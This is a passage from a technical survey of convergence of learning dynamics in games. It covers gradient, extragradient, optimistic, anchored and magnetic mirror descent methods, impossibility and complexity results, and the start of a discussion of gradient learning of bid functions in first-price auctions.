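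If η < 2λ, the distance to every equilibrium never grows, and the squared gradients have a finite sum. Co-coercivity also implies that a step never increases the distance between two profiles. Applying this to xₜ and xₜ₊₁ shows that ‖F(xₜ)‖ never increases, so the squared gradient at the last iterate falls at least as fast as 1/t. The argument doesn't apply to the xy game because no positive λ satisfies the definition there. Corrected updates such as the extragradient method give last-iterate rates even in games that are only monotone.

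### Noisy gradients

Convergence is harder to guarantee when players have only estimates of their gradients. Mertikopoulos and Zhou study this case for dual averaging, which is follow-the-regularised-leader applied to the sum of past gradient estimates. They assume the estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance.

They prove that in a game with concave (or pseudo-concave) payoffs, any profile to which play converges with positive probability is a Nash equilibrium. This holds for step sizes that are constant or shrink no faster than 1/n, where n counts the steps. To see why, suppose play converged to a profile from which one player could gain by deviating. That player's gradient would keep favouring the deviation, so the deviation's accumulated advantage would grow without limit. The update's penalty can offset only a bounded advantage, so the player would eventually move away.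 The theorem does not guarantee that play converges, and in matching pennies it does not.

If the set of equilibria is globally variationally stable, dual averaging without noise converges to it for step sizes 1/n^β with 0 < β ≤ 1. With noise, β must also exceed 1/2 and F must be Lipschitz, and convergence then occurs with probability 1. In both cases, the penalty must meet a technical condition, which the entropy and squared-length penalties satisfy. The result covers strictly monotone games and games with a concave potential, but not matching pennies.

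In a μ-strongly monotone game, gradient noise of variance σ² adds at most η²σ² to the expected squared error at each step, so with a small fixed step size η the bound on that error levels off at about ησ²/(2μ). If the step size shrinks like 1/t instead, the expected squared error falls to zero at a rate of 1/t.

In co-coercive games, the pull towards equilibrium can be arbitrarily weak, which makes noise harder to control. *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) showed that noisy gradient ascent converges with probability 1 if the noise has bounded variance. It proved a rate of 1/√T for the average over T steps, but needed further conditions on the noise to prove a rate for the last iterate. Chandak and colleagues proved the first last-iterate rate for noise that does not fade near equilibrium. They let the variance grow with the squared size of the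 strategies, which can be any real vectors. With step sizes that shrink like t^(−2/3), the expected ‖F(xₜ)‖² is at most of order log(t)/t^(1/3).

Later the same year, *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation* (Tamizholi, Chandak and Singh, 2026) improved the rate to log²(t)/√t for noise of bounded variance, using step sizes of order 1/√t. Ignoring logarithms, halving the new bound takes four times as many iterations, compared with eight times for the old one. If the variance grows with the size of the strategies, the rate comes arbitrarily close to 1/√t, but the step sizes must shrink faster than 1/√t. This is because a co-coercive game can have a line of equilibria, along which nothing pulls the players back. Noise proportional to their position then compounds, and with larger step sizes the expected squared gradient can grow without limit.

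Tamizholi and colleagues also constructed worst cases for step sizes that shrink like a power of t, and these match their upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. Convergence can be much faster when the noise disappears at equilibrium. This happens, for example, if each player updates only with probability q at each step and multiplies the exact gradient by 1/q when it does. The rate is then close to 1/t, as it is without noise. All these rates are for the size of the gradient and do not directly bound exploitability or the distance to equilibrium.

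### Local stability, missed equilibria and false ones

Where no global condition holds, the Jacobian still describes what happens near a point x* with F(x*) = 0 inside the strategy sets. One gradient step turns a small error e into approximately (I + ηJ)e, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue −a + bi of J multiplies its part of the error by a factor of size

√((1 − ηa)² + η²b²)

This is below 1 exactly when a > 0 and η < 2a/(a² + b²). So if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, small enough steps converge from nearby starting points. For the two firms, the limit is η = 2/3, which is why a step size of 0.7 failed. In the xy game, a = 0, so no step size works. The two firms with unequal price coefficients have negative eigenvalues whatever those coefficients are, so their equilibrium attracts nearby play even when the game is not monotone.

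An attracting point may not be an equilibrium, and gradient ascent may fail to converge to an equilibrium even when it starts nearby. Whether a player can gain from a small deviation depends on the curvature of that player's payoff in their own strategy, which is a diagonal block of J, while stability depends on the whole matrix. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) demonstrated both cases with simple quadratic games in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*.

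Gradient play can miss an equilibrium. In one example, two players choose x and y between −1 and 1, and both earn 2xy − x²/2 − y²/2. If one plays 0, the other's unique best response is 0, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. But the Jacobian of the players' gradients has eigenvalues 1 and −3, and near this point each step multiplies x + y by 1 + η, where η is the step size. Unless x + y starts at exactly zero, small steps take the players to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which are also equilibria and where each player earns 1 instead of 0.

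Gradient ascent can also fail in the opposite way, by converging to a point that is not an equilibrium. In one example, the second player earns x² + 2xy + y²/2 and the first player loses that amount, where the first player chooses x, the second chooses y, and both can be any real number. The game gradient is (−2x − 2y, 2x + y), and its Jacobian has eigenvalues of about −0.5 ± 1.32i, so play spirals into (0, 0) when η is below 0.5. This point is not an equilibrium, because when x = 0 the second player earns y²/2, which makes y = 0 the worst choice. When the second player moves y away from 0, the first player moves x in the opposite direction, which reverses the sign of the second player's gradient and brings both back.

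The table shows the general pattern Mazumdar and colleagues found. An equilibrium is regular here if every player's payoff has zero slope and strictly negative curvature in that player's own strategy. The equilibrium of the xy game is not regular because the curvature is zero.

| Type of game | Does every regular equilibrium attract gradient play? | Is every attracting point with F = 0 and stable eigenvalues a local equilibrium? |
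|---|---|---|
| Potential | No | Yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| General | No | No |

They also proved that gradient play almost never converges to a strict saddle, a point where J has eigenvalues with positive and negative real parts and none with zero real part. If the Jacobian's norm is at most L, step sizes are below 1/L, and updates never leave an open, convex strategy set, then the starting points that lead to strict saddles have total volume zero. A version for noisy gradients requires noise that pushes in every direction. Avoiding strict saddles may be harmless in a potential game, because players who converge reach another equilibrium, but in other games the saddle may be the equilibrium one wanted to find.

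### Linear-quadratic games

To find out how often gradient play would miss an equilibrium, Mazumdar and colleagues turned to linear-quadratic games, a benchmark for learning in multi-agent control. The players jointly steer a state z, here a vector of two numbers, which evolves as

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

Player i chooses a feedback matrix Kᵢ and applies the control uᵢ = −Kᵢz, where z is the state. The player's cost is the sum over time of zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ, where Qᵢ penalises states away from zero and Rᵢ penalises effort. A policy gradient method follows the gradient of this cost with respect to Kᵢ, and with one player it converges to the optimum.

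These games have a specialised solver based on Riccati equations, which are matrix equations from control theory. For fixed feedback matrices, player i's total cost from state z is zᵀPᵢz, where

Pᵢ = (A − B₁K₁ − B₂K₂)ᵀ Pᵢ (A − B₁K₁ − B₂K₂) + KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ + Qᵢ

At an equilibrium, each Kᵢ must also be the best response given Pᵢ and the other player's feedback. An iterative method solves these coupled equations without following the players' gradients, so it can find an equilibrium that gradient play would not converge to.

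The researchers fixed B₁, B₂, Q₁ and R₁ and varied either the second player's effort cost or one entry of that player's state cost between 0 and 1. For each setting, they sampled 1,000 matrices A, drawing each entry uniformly between 0 and 1. They then solved each game with the Riccati method and computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the equilibrium. They repeated the procedure ten times.

In the worst settings, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in about 25% of games. The lowest frequency is unclear, because the paper gives a range of 0% to 25% but also reports at least 5% in every setting. These frequencies come from the eigenvalue test, not from running policy gradient. They describe one small family of games with a two-dimensional state, so they show that the problem is not a rare coincidence but do not estimate how often it occurs in larger control problems.

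### What the impossibility theorems forbid

Gradient ascent is an uncoupled rule, meaning that a player's move depends on the current profile and that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule in continuous time can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with a single equilibrium. Their theorem does not cover rules that use memory or randomness.

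Hart and Mas-Colell later found an uncoupled rule that uses randomness and almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes another random rule, which H. Peyton Young proved converges almost surely to an equilibrium where each player plays a single action, in every weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting point, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to such an equilibrium.

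In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. A rule may use all players' payoffs and unlimited computation, but it must be continuous and deterministic and depend only on the current profile. They require the game's equilibria to be exactly the rule's chain recurrent points, which are the points that play can return to with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. This excludes cycles, including those that small rounding errors could create. They give a two-player game with three actions per player for which no such rule meets the requirement.

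The proof uses topology. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in a four-dimensional strategy space. If the loop attracted play from everywhere, in the sense of the definition, it would have the same number of holes of each dimension as the strategy space. The loop has a hole but the strategy space has none, so play from some starting points must stay away from the loop.

Milionis and colleagues' summary of this result, that every rule has starting points that do not end at an equilibrium, is true only under their strict definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial rule, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, reaches an equilibrium from every start in every game. The theorem also depends on a degenerate game, one with a numerical coincidence that almost no games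 have. In any nondegenerate game, a rule satisfies even the strict definition if it moves towards a chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the players' total gain from deviating.

A second theorem in the 2022 paper replaces exact equilibria with ε-approximate ones, for ε up to about 0.09 on payoffs between 0 and 1. It applies to a set of games with positive volume, so it does not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. But it excludes only learning rules whose chain recurrent profiles are exactly the approximate equilibria, and does not prevent a rule from converging to one of them.

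### Computational limits

The rule that heads straight for an equilibrium has no practical use because it requires finding the equilibrium first, which is the PPAD-hard problem described earlier. Biggar and colleagues therefore asked whether a rule whose steps each take polynomial time can converge in every game. They proved that if one could compute each step of the straight-line rule in polynomial time in every game, all PPAD problems could be solved in polynomial time. This is because the direction of a single step defines a line that contains an equilibrium, and an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium on a given line.

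They also considered rules with a Lyapunov function, a measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If both the rule and this function could be computed efficiently in every game, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. If the two classes differ, no efficient method that behaves like ordinary hill climbing can reach equilibrium in every game.

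The question is open for rules without such a measure of progress. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule that is quick to compute at each step and converges in every game would also imply polynomial-time algorithms for all of PPAD. This is hard to prove because the rule might need exponentially many steps, so it would not immediately provide a fast algorithm. They showed that, if PPAD problems are hard, no proof can succeed merely by querying the rule at polynomially many profiles and extracting an equilibrium from the answers. Under the same assumption, standard hardness results already rule out a rule that is quick to compute at each step and gets close to equilibrium in polynomially many steps in every game.

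First-order methods face a proven limit in zero-sum games without concave payoffs. In 2021 Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis studied problems in which one player minimises and the other maximises the same smooth function, under constraints that link their choices. They proved that finding an approximate local min-max point, from which neither player can gain much by a small permitted move, is PPAD-complete. They also proved that any algorithm that can query only the function's values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, the inverse of the allowed error, and the function's smoothness constants. This query bound holds whether or not PPAD problems are hard. Neither result covers zero-sum games in mixed strategies, where the payoffs are linear in each player's strategy and one player's choice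 does not restrict the other's.

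## Extragradient, optimistic and regularised methods

In the xy game, simultaneous gradient ascent spirals outwards because both players use the gradient at the point they are leaving. Suppose they could use the gradient at the point where they will arrive. Writing z for the pair (x, y), this implicit step is

z′ = z + ηF(z′)

In the xy game F(z′) is at right angles to z′, so ‖z‖² = ‖z′ − ηF(z′)‖² = (1 + η²)‖z′‖². The implicit step therefore divides the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), whereas an ordinary step multiplies it by that factor. But the players need to know z′ to compute the gradient that takes them there, which usually means solving a system of equations at every step. Optimisation theorists call the implicit update the proximal point method. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the two classic corrections to gradient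 ascent approximate it with little computation.

### Extragradient: a trial step first

In 1976 G. M. Korpelevich proposed that players take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and then use that gradient to move from the original point:

h = z + ηF(z)
z′ = z + ηF(h)

From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the gradient is (0, −1) and the trial point is (1, −0.1). The gradient there is (−0.1, −1), so the real step goes from (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.1). The distance from equilibrium falls to 0.995, whereas an ordinary step would have raised it to 1.005.

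In the xy game, applying F twice reverses the sign of a point, because F(y, −x) = (−x, −y). Substituting the first line into the second therefore gives

z′ = z + ηF(z) − η²z = (1 − η²)z + ηF(z)

The vectors z and F(z) have equal length and are at right angles, so

‖z′‖² = [(1 − η²)² + η²] ‖z‖² = (1 − η² + η⁴) ‖z‖²

Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for every η below 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls from 1 to about 0.61 in 100 steps. The best step size is about 0.71, which reduces the distance tenfold in 16 steps.

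The same idea works well beyond this game. Take any game without constraints that satisfies the Minty condition, with equilibrium z* and a gradient with Lipschitz constant L. Expanding the square gives

‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² + 2ηF(h) · (z − z*) + η²‖F(h)‖²

Now replace z by h − ηF(z). The Minty condition at the trial point says that F(h) · (h − z*) ≤ 0, so

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − 2η²F(h) · F(z) + η²‖F(h)‖²
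= ‖z − z*‖² − η²‖F(z)‖² + η²‖F(h) − F(z)‖²
≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖²

If η is below 1/L, every step brings the players closer to equilibrium unless the gradient is already zero. In the xy game, L is 1 and all the inequalities hold with equality. With constraints, the players project both the trial step and the real one.

### Optimistic gradient: reusing the last gradient

Extragradient computes two gradients per step, which doubles the cost when gradients are expensive. In 1980 L. D. Popov removed one of them by taking the trial step along the gradient left over from the previous trial point:

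h(t) = z(t) + ηF(h(t−1))
z(t+1) = z(t) + ηF(h(t))

Only F(h(t)) is new at each step. Without constraints, the trial points follow a rule of their own:

h(t+1) = h(t) + η[F(h(t)) + (F(h(t)) − F(h(t−1)))]

Each player adds the gradient's most recent change to the current gradient, as a forecast of the next change. Machine learning researchers later called this form optimistic gradient ascent.

In the xy game, the first step from (1, 0) is an ordinary one because there is no earlier gradient, and it leads to (1, −0.1). The gradient has then changed from (0, −1) to (−0.1, −1), so the forecast is (−0.2, −1) and the next point is (0.98, −0.2). After this start, each step multiplies the distance by roughly

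√((1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2)

for η below 1/2. With η = 0.1 this is 0.995, and after 100 steps the distance is again about 0.61, with half as many gradient evaluations.

Popov proved that the last iterate converges in two-player zero-sum games with concave payoffs and an L-Lipschitz gradient, for any step size η below 1/(3L). Orabona (2026) reproduces the proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* and notes that it was so little known that later researchers published weaker results.

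### Anchoring to the starting point

Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, added a fading pull towards the starting point z(0) to both halves of the extragradient step:

h = z(t) + (z(0) − z(t))/(t + 2) + ηF(z(t))
z(t+1) = z(t) + (z(0) − z(t))/(t + 2) + ηF(h)

Pulling players back towards an arbitrary point they have already left damps the rotation, and the pull fades quickly enough not to hold them away from equilibrium. In the xy game, the pull has a strength of about 1/t and the rotation a strength of η, so the two balance at a distance of about 1/(ηt) from equilibrium.

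The table compares distances from equilibrium for η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0).

| Update | Gradients per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient ascent | 1 | 1.64 | 145 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 0.15 | 0.010 |

Anchoring has the smaller error at first, but the other two corrections overtake it because their error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Anchoring is most useful in games where that factor is very close to 1.

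Anchoring also works without the trial step, though more slowly. Earlier work guaranteed that without it the squared gradient falls like 1/t^(2−2p) for a parameter p between 1/2 and 1, which is always slower than 1/t. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) improves on this rate.

### Regularisation and magnetic mirror descent

Another way to stop the cycling is to change the game. The damped xy game did this by adding a pull towards zero, which was already its equilibrium. Regularised methods add a similar pull towards a reference strategy, which is generally not an equilibrium, so the pull shifts the point they converge to away from the original game's equilibrium.

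Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, calls the reference strategy the magnet. Let q be the list of expected payoffs of a player's actions at step t, π(t) the player's current mixed strategy and ρ the magnet. The next strategy is the π that maximises

q · π − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π(t))

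where KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from ρ. The first term rewards a high payoff. The second keeps the strategy near the magnet, with a strength α called the temperature. The third keeps it near the current strategy and so limits the size of the step. Rudolph and colleagues point out that generic policy gradient methods in deep learning contain counterparts of all three.

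The maximiser has a closed form:

π(t+1)(a) ∝ [π(t)(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

The rock-paper-scissors opponent from earlier plays rock half the time, so rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1/4 and −1/4 against it. If the player starts from the uniform strategy, with a uniform magnet and α = η = 0.5, one update gives probabilities of 0.332, 0.367 and 0.301. If the opponent never changed, the player would settle at 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186, whereas the best response is to play paper every time.

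When both players use the rule with a uniform magnet, they converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(q(a)/α). Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 to describe players who usually, but not always, pick the better action. Sokota and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum matrix games the divergence from this equilibrium is multiplied by at most 1/(1 + ηα) at each step if η ≤ α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. They also proved a version of this result for sequential games.

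A quantal response equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium when α is small. Each player's strategy maximises payoff plus α times entropy, and the entropy of a strategy over n actions is between 0 and log n, so no player can gain more than α log n by deviating. But a small α requires a small step size. With L = 1 and the largest permitted step, reducing the divergence tenfold takes about 230 steps for α = 0.1 and about 23,000 for α = 0.01.

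Sokota and colleagues tested the method on four matrix games from a variant of the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. It converged exponentially fast, as did two earlier extragradient-type algorithms for the same equilibria. The earlier algorithms each need two updates per iteration, and one also needs an extra gradient.

### Moving the magnet

The xy game shows what a fixed magnet does and how to undo it. Replacing the divergences with half the squared distance gives a quadratic version of the update:

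z(t+1) = [z(t) + αη m + ηF(z(t))] / (1 + αη)

where m is the magnet. The players come to rest where the pull and the gradient cancel, at α(m − z) + F(z) = 0. For a magnet at (1, 1) and α = 0.5, this gives

0.5(1 − x) + y = 0
0.5(1 − y) − x = 0

with the solution x = 0.6, y = −0.2. With η = 0.5 each step multiplies the distance to this rest point by 0.89, exactly the rate in the theorem. The method therefore converges quickly, but to a point 0.63 away from the equilibrium at (0, 0).

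Moving the magnet to (0.6, −0.2) and repeating the process gives a new rest point at (0.04, −0.28), which is 0.28 from the origin. Each round multiplies the distance by α/√(1 + α²), which is about 0.45, so ten rounds reduce it from 1.41 to about 0.0005. The rest point satisfies z = m + F(z)/α, so each round is an implicit step of size 1/α from the magnet. The inner updates solve the equation that made the implicit step impractical.

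The practical versions have weaker theoretical support. Sokota and colleagues let the magnet trail behind the current strategy or reduced α over time, and both variants approached Nash equilibria in small sequential games. However, *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent for reinforcement learning in zero-sum games, reports that no convergence results are known for the method when the magnet moves or α decreases.

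### Rates and lower bounds

Some papers measure progress by the players' total gain from deviating, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the duality gap, and others by the squared gradient ‖F‖². If payoffs are concave and no two strategy profiles are further than D apart, the total gain is at most D‖F‖. So if the squared gradient falls like 1/T, the total gain falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The table states all rates for the total gain.

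| Method | Average iterate, zero-sum games | Last iterate, monotone games |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient ascent | 1/√T | Need not converge |
| Extragradient and optimistic gradient | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Anchored extragradient | – | 1/T |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | – | 1/T |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 1/T | No common rate, even in 2×2 zero-sum games |

The 1/T rate for averages is optimal: as Yoon and Ryu recount, no method that uses only gradients can reduce the duality gap faster in the worst case. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (2020) established a lower bound of 1/√T for the last iterate of extragradient and similar methods.

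Matching upper bounds came later. *Extragradient Method* (2021) proved that the squared gradient at extragradient's last iterate falls like 1/T in monotone games without constraints. In 2022 Cai, in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved the 1/√T rate for both methods on arbitrary convex strategy sets. The same year Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, gave a computer-assisted proof that the squared gradient of the optimistic method also falls like 1/T.

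The last iterate of extragradient can be slower than the average, even though the method converges at a linear rate in the xy game. An example is the game in which the first player maximises x₁y₁ + c·x₂y₂ for a small c. The first pair, (x₁, y₁), keeps L at 1, so the step size cannot be increased to suit the second pair, (x₂, y₂). With η = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the second pair starts at distance 1 from the equilibrium and is still 0.61 away after 10,000 steps, where its gradient has size 0.061. By then the pair has circled the equilibrium about 16 times, so the points nearly cancel and the gradient at their average is only about 0.0006.

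The last iterate eventually does better for any fixed c, but for any fixed T there is a c of order 1/√T for which it has barely moved. In this example, anchoring also reduces the last iterate's gradient to about 0.0006.

Yoon and Ryu proved this advantage in general. With slowly varying step sizes, their anchored method guarantees

‖F(z(t))‖² ≤ 27L²‖z(0) − z*‖² / ((t + 1)(t + 2))

in monotone games without constraints. They also proved that no deterministic method that builds its steps from past gradients can beat the 1/t² rate by more than a constant factor. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, designed the accelerated optimistic gradient method, which has a last-iterate rate of 1/T in multiplayer monotone games and also keeps a player's regret to the order of √T against arbitrary opponents.

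All these rates assume exact gradients. When players observe only the payoffs of the actions they played, they must also explore, and convergence is much slower. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) lists recent last-iterate guarantees for matrix games with this feedback that scale as t^(−1/8), t^(−1/5) and t^(−1/4).

### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can be slow

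Optimistic multiplicative weights applies the same forecast to multiplicative weights. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by e^(η × (2 × latest payoff − previous payoff)) and rescales. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that each player's regret grows only like log T, even in general games. Researchers had also proved that its last iterate converges at a linear rate in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, but the constants in that rate depend on the game and can be arbitrarily bad.

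Cai, Kroer and colleagues proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) that this dependence is unavoidable. In their example, the row player pays the column player the following amounts, where δ is small.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is almost 1, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability just under 1/2. The column player can gain up to 1 by choosing column 2 instead of column 1, but at most δ by choosing column 1 instead of column 2.

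Both players start by playing each action with probability 1/2. Column 2 has the higher payoff at first, so the column player soon moves well away from column 1, and the row player moves towards row 1. Once the row player almost always plays row 1, column 1 becomes better, but by at most δ per step, so the column player needs on the order of 1/δ steps to return to probability 1/2. Row 1 does better than row 2 throughout, and its accumulated advantage grows to the order of 1/δ.

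When the column player passes the equilibrium, row 2 becomes the better row. But the row player's strategy depends on the accumulated total, which takes about 1/δ more steps to cancel. Meanwhile the column player keeps moving towards column 1 and overshoots by an amount that does not shrink with δ. The duality gap is therefore still above a fixed constant after about 1/δ steps. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no rate holds for all 2×2 games.

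This happens because the method never discards old payoffs. The result covers optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with a constant step size and any of several penalties, including the squared-length penalty. Optimistic gradient ascent avoids the problem because it projects after each step. Once the probability of row 1 reaches 1, the projection discards any further advantage, and the probability starts to fall as soon as the gradient reverses. Cai and colleagues conjecture that changing the step size over time would not help, and their experiments with an adaptive step size showed the same cycling.

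*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise account for zero-sum games with a unique interior equilibrium. The analysis uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the current strategies, which plain multiplicative weights never reduces in such games. With a small constant step size η, the optimistic version reduces this divergence at every step by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4, where V is the variance of each player's action payoffs, weighted by that player's current probabilities and summed over the two players.

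This variance is close to zero near the boundary. If a player has two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the variance is 0.25 when both are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has probability 0.99. In simulations with δ = 0.01, Cai and colleagues found that the probability of row 1 came within e^(−50) of 1, so they needed 1,000 digits of precision. At that point the row player's variance is below 10^(−21), and progress depends almost entirely on the column player.

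The number of steps needed can grow exponentially in 1/m, where m is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of this form. A nearly degenerate payoff matrix can also slow convergence, even when the equilibrium is uniform.

They found that the answer also depends on how closeness to equilibrium is measured. In 2×2 games with an interior equilibrium and a uniform start, at least one of the first T profiles has a duality gap of order √(log T / T) or less. Yet for every T there is such a game in which all of those profiles are at a total variation distance of at least 1/3 from the equilibrium. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, added over the players.

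### Convergence without a rate, and harmonic games

Orabona proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game where strategies are probability distributions, payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy, and gradients are L-Lipschitz. The result requires players to start with positive probability on every action and use a constant step size below 1/(3L). Earlier proofs assumed a unique equilibrium, payoffs linear in each strategy, or a start close to the solution.

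Optimistic gradient ascent slows down only near an equilibrium, but multiplicative weights may also slow down because some probabilities are close to zero, which made convergence harder to prove. Orabona, with help from ChatGPT, found the argument that rules out stopping at a point that is not an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it is consistent with the lower bounds.

In 2026, Michail Fasoulakis and colleagues proved a linear convergence rate for an extragradient variant of multiplicative weights in two-player zero-sum games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best attainable rate is not fully understood even for these games.

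Outside zero-sum games, the main new result concerns harmonic games, in which the players' incentives to deviate balance out. In a harmonic game, for every combination of actions, the gains and losses each player would get from switching to each other action sum to zero when multiplied by fixed positive weights. In matching pennies, for example, when both coins show heads, the first player would lose 2 by switching and the second would gain 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, but harmonic games can also have many players, payoffs that do not sum to a constant, and a game gradient that is not monotone.

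Like the xy game, harmonic games have an interior equilibrium x* for which F(x) · (x − x*) = 0 at every profile x, once each player's part of the gradient is weighted. This is the Minty condition with equality. In October 2026, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that the optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularised-leader converge at a linear rate in these games. The result covers entropy and several other penalties, and it requires a small constant step size and a technical regularity condition. When there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the players reach. As before, the rate depends on the game, and convergence can be very slow.

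The same paper proves that in harmonic games where players interact only in pairs, the plain method moves away from every interior equilibrium at a geometric rate, as long as play stays within a fixed divergence of that equilibrium. This sharpens the earlier result that multiplicative weights drifts to the boundary in zero-sum games. Any finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part, but a method that behaves well on each part may not converge on their sum.

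Whether a correction is worth using depends on how much the gradient rotates. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2022) tried several of these dynamics on auctions, resource-allocation contests and a game about visibility. Simultaneous gradient ascent converged in all the games they tested, and the alternatives did not improve on it. They point out that symmetry between bidders makes many auctions potential games, in which the gradient does not rotate.

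## Turning bid functions into variables that a gradient can change

Two obstacles prevent the direct use of gradients in auctions. First, a bidder needs a bid for every valuation they might have, so a strategy is a function rather than a short list of numbers. Second, the bidder's payoff jumps where their bid overtakes the highest rival bid, so it has no derivative there.

A first-price auction with two bidders shows both problems. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The two valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose bidder 2 always bids half their valuation. Their bids are then uniform between 0 and 1/2, so a bid b in that range wins with probability 2b. If bidder 1 has valuation v, the expected payoff of bidding b is 2b(v − b). Its slope is 2v − 4b, so the payoff is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half the valuation is therefore a best response to itself, which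 makes it a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the valuation, as Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) note in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*.

### Why the slope of a single auction misleads

Suppose bidder 1 has valuation 0.8 and bids 0.3 against this opponent. They win 60% of the time and earn 0.5 when they do, so their expected payoff is 0.30. The slope of the expected payoff with respect to the bid is 2 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.4, so they should bid more.

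Machine learning software usually estimates such a slope by simulating many cases, differentiating the payoff in each, and averaging the results. Here that method gives the wrong sign. When the bidder wins, the payoff is 0.8 − b, which has slope −1. When the bidder loses, the payoff and its slope are both 0. The average slope is −0.6, so a bidder following it would bid less.

The missing part comes from auctions whose result changes. Raising the bid by 0.01 costs 0.01 in the 60% of auctions the bidder was already winning, or 0.006 on average. It also wins another 2% of auctions, each worth about 0.5, which adds 0.010. The net gain is 0.004, in line with the slope of 0.4. But in any one simulated auction, a small enough increase almost never turns a loss into a win, so the derivative includes the cost but not the benefit. In *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer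 and colleagues, 2021), bidders trained on this estimate all ended up bidding 0 at every valuation.

The expected payoff is smooth because averaging over the opponent's valuations removes the jump. Researchers have developed three ways to find its slope.

### Neural pseudogradient ascent

Heidekrüger and colleagues represent the bid function with a neural network that takes a valuation and returns a bid. The variables are the network's parameters θ. Their standard network has two hidden layers of ten units, which gives 141 parameters for a single item. Its output layer cannot produce a negative bid, so no projection is needed.

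Their method, neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), never differentiates the payoff. Kohring (2024) gives the full procedure in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria*. At each step, every bidder does the following:

1. Draw a large batch of valuations for all bidders and compute the average payoff of the current network.
2. Make P copies of the network and add random noise εₚ to the parameters of copy p. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.
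3. Let each copy bid against the opponents' current networks. Its fitness φₚ is its average payoff minus that of the unperturbed network.
4. Estimate the gradient as (1/(σ²P)) Σₚ φₚεₚ, and move θ along it.

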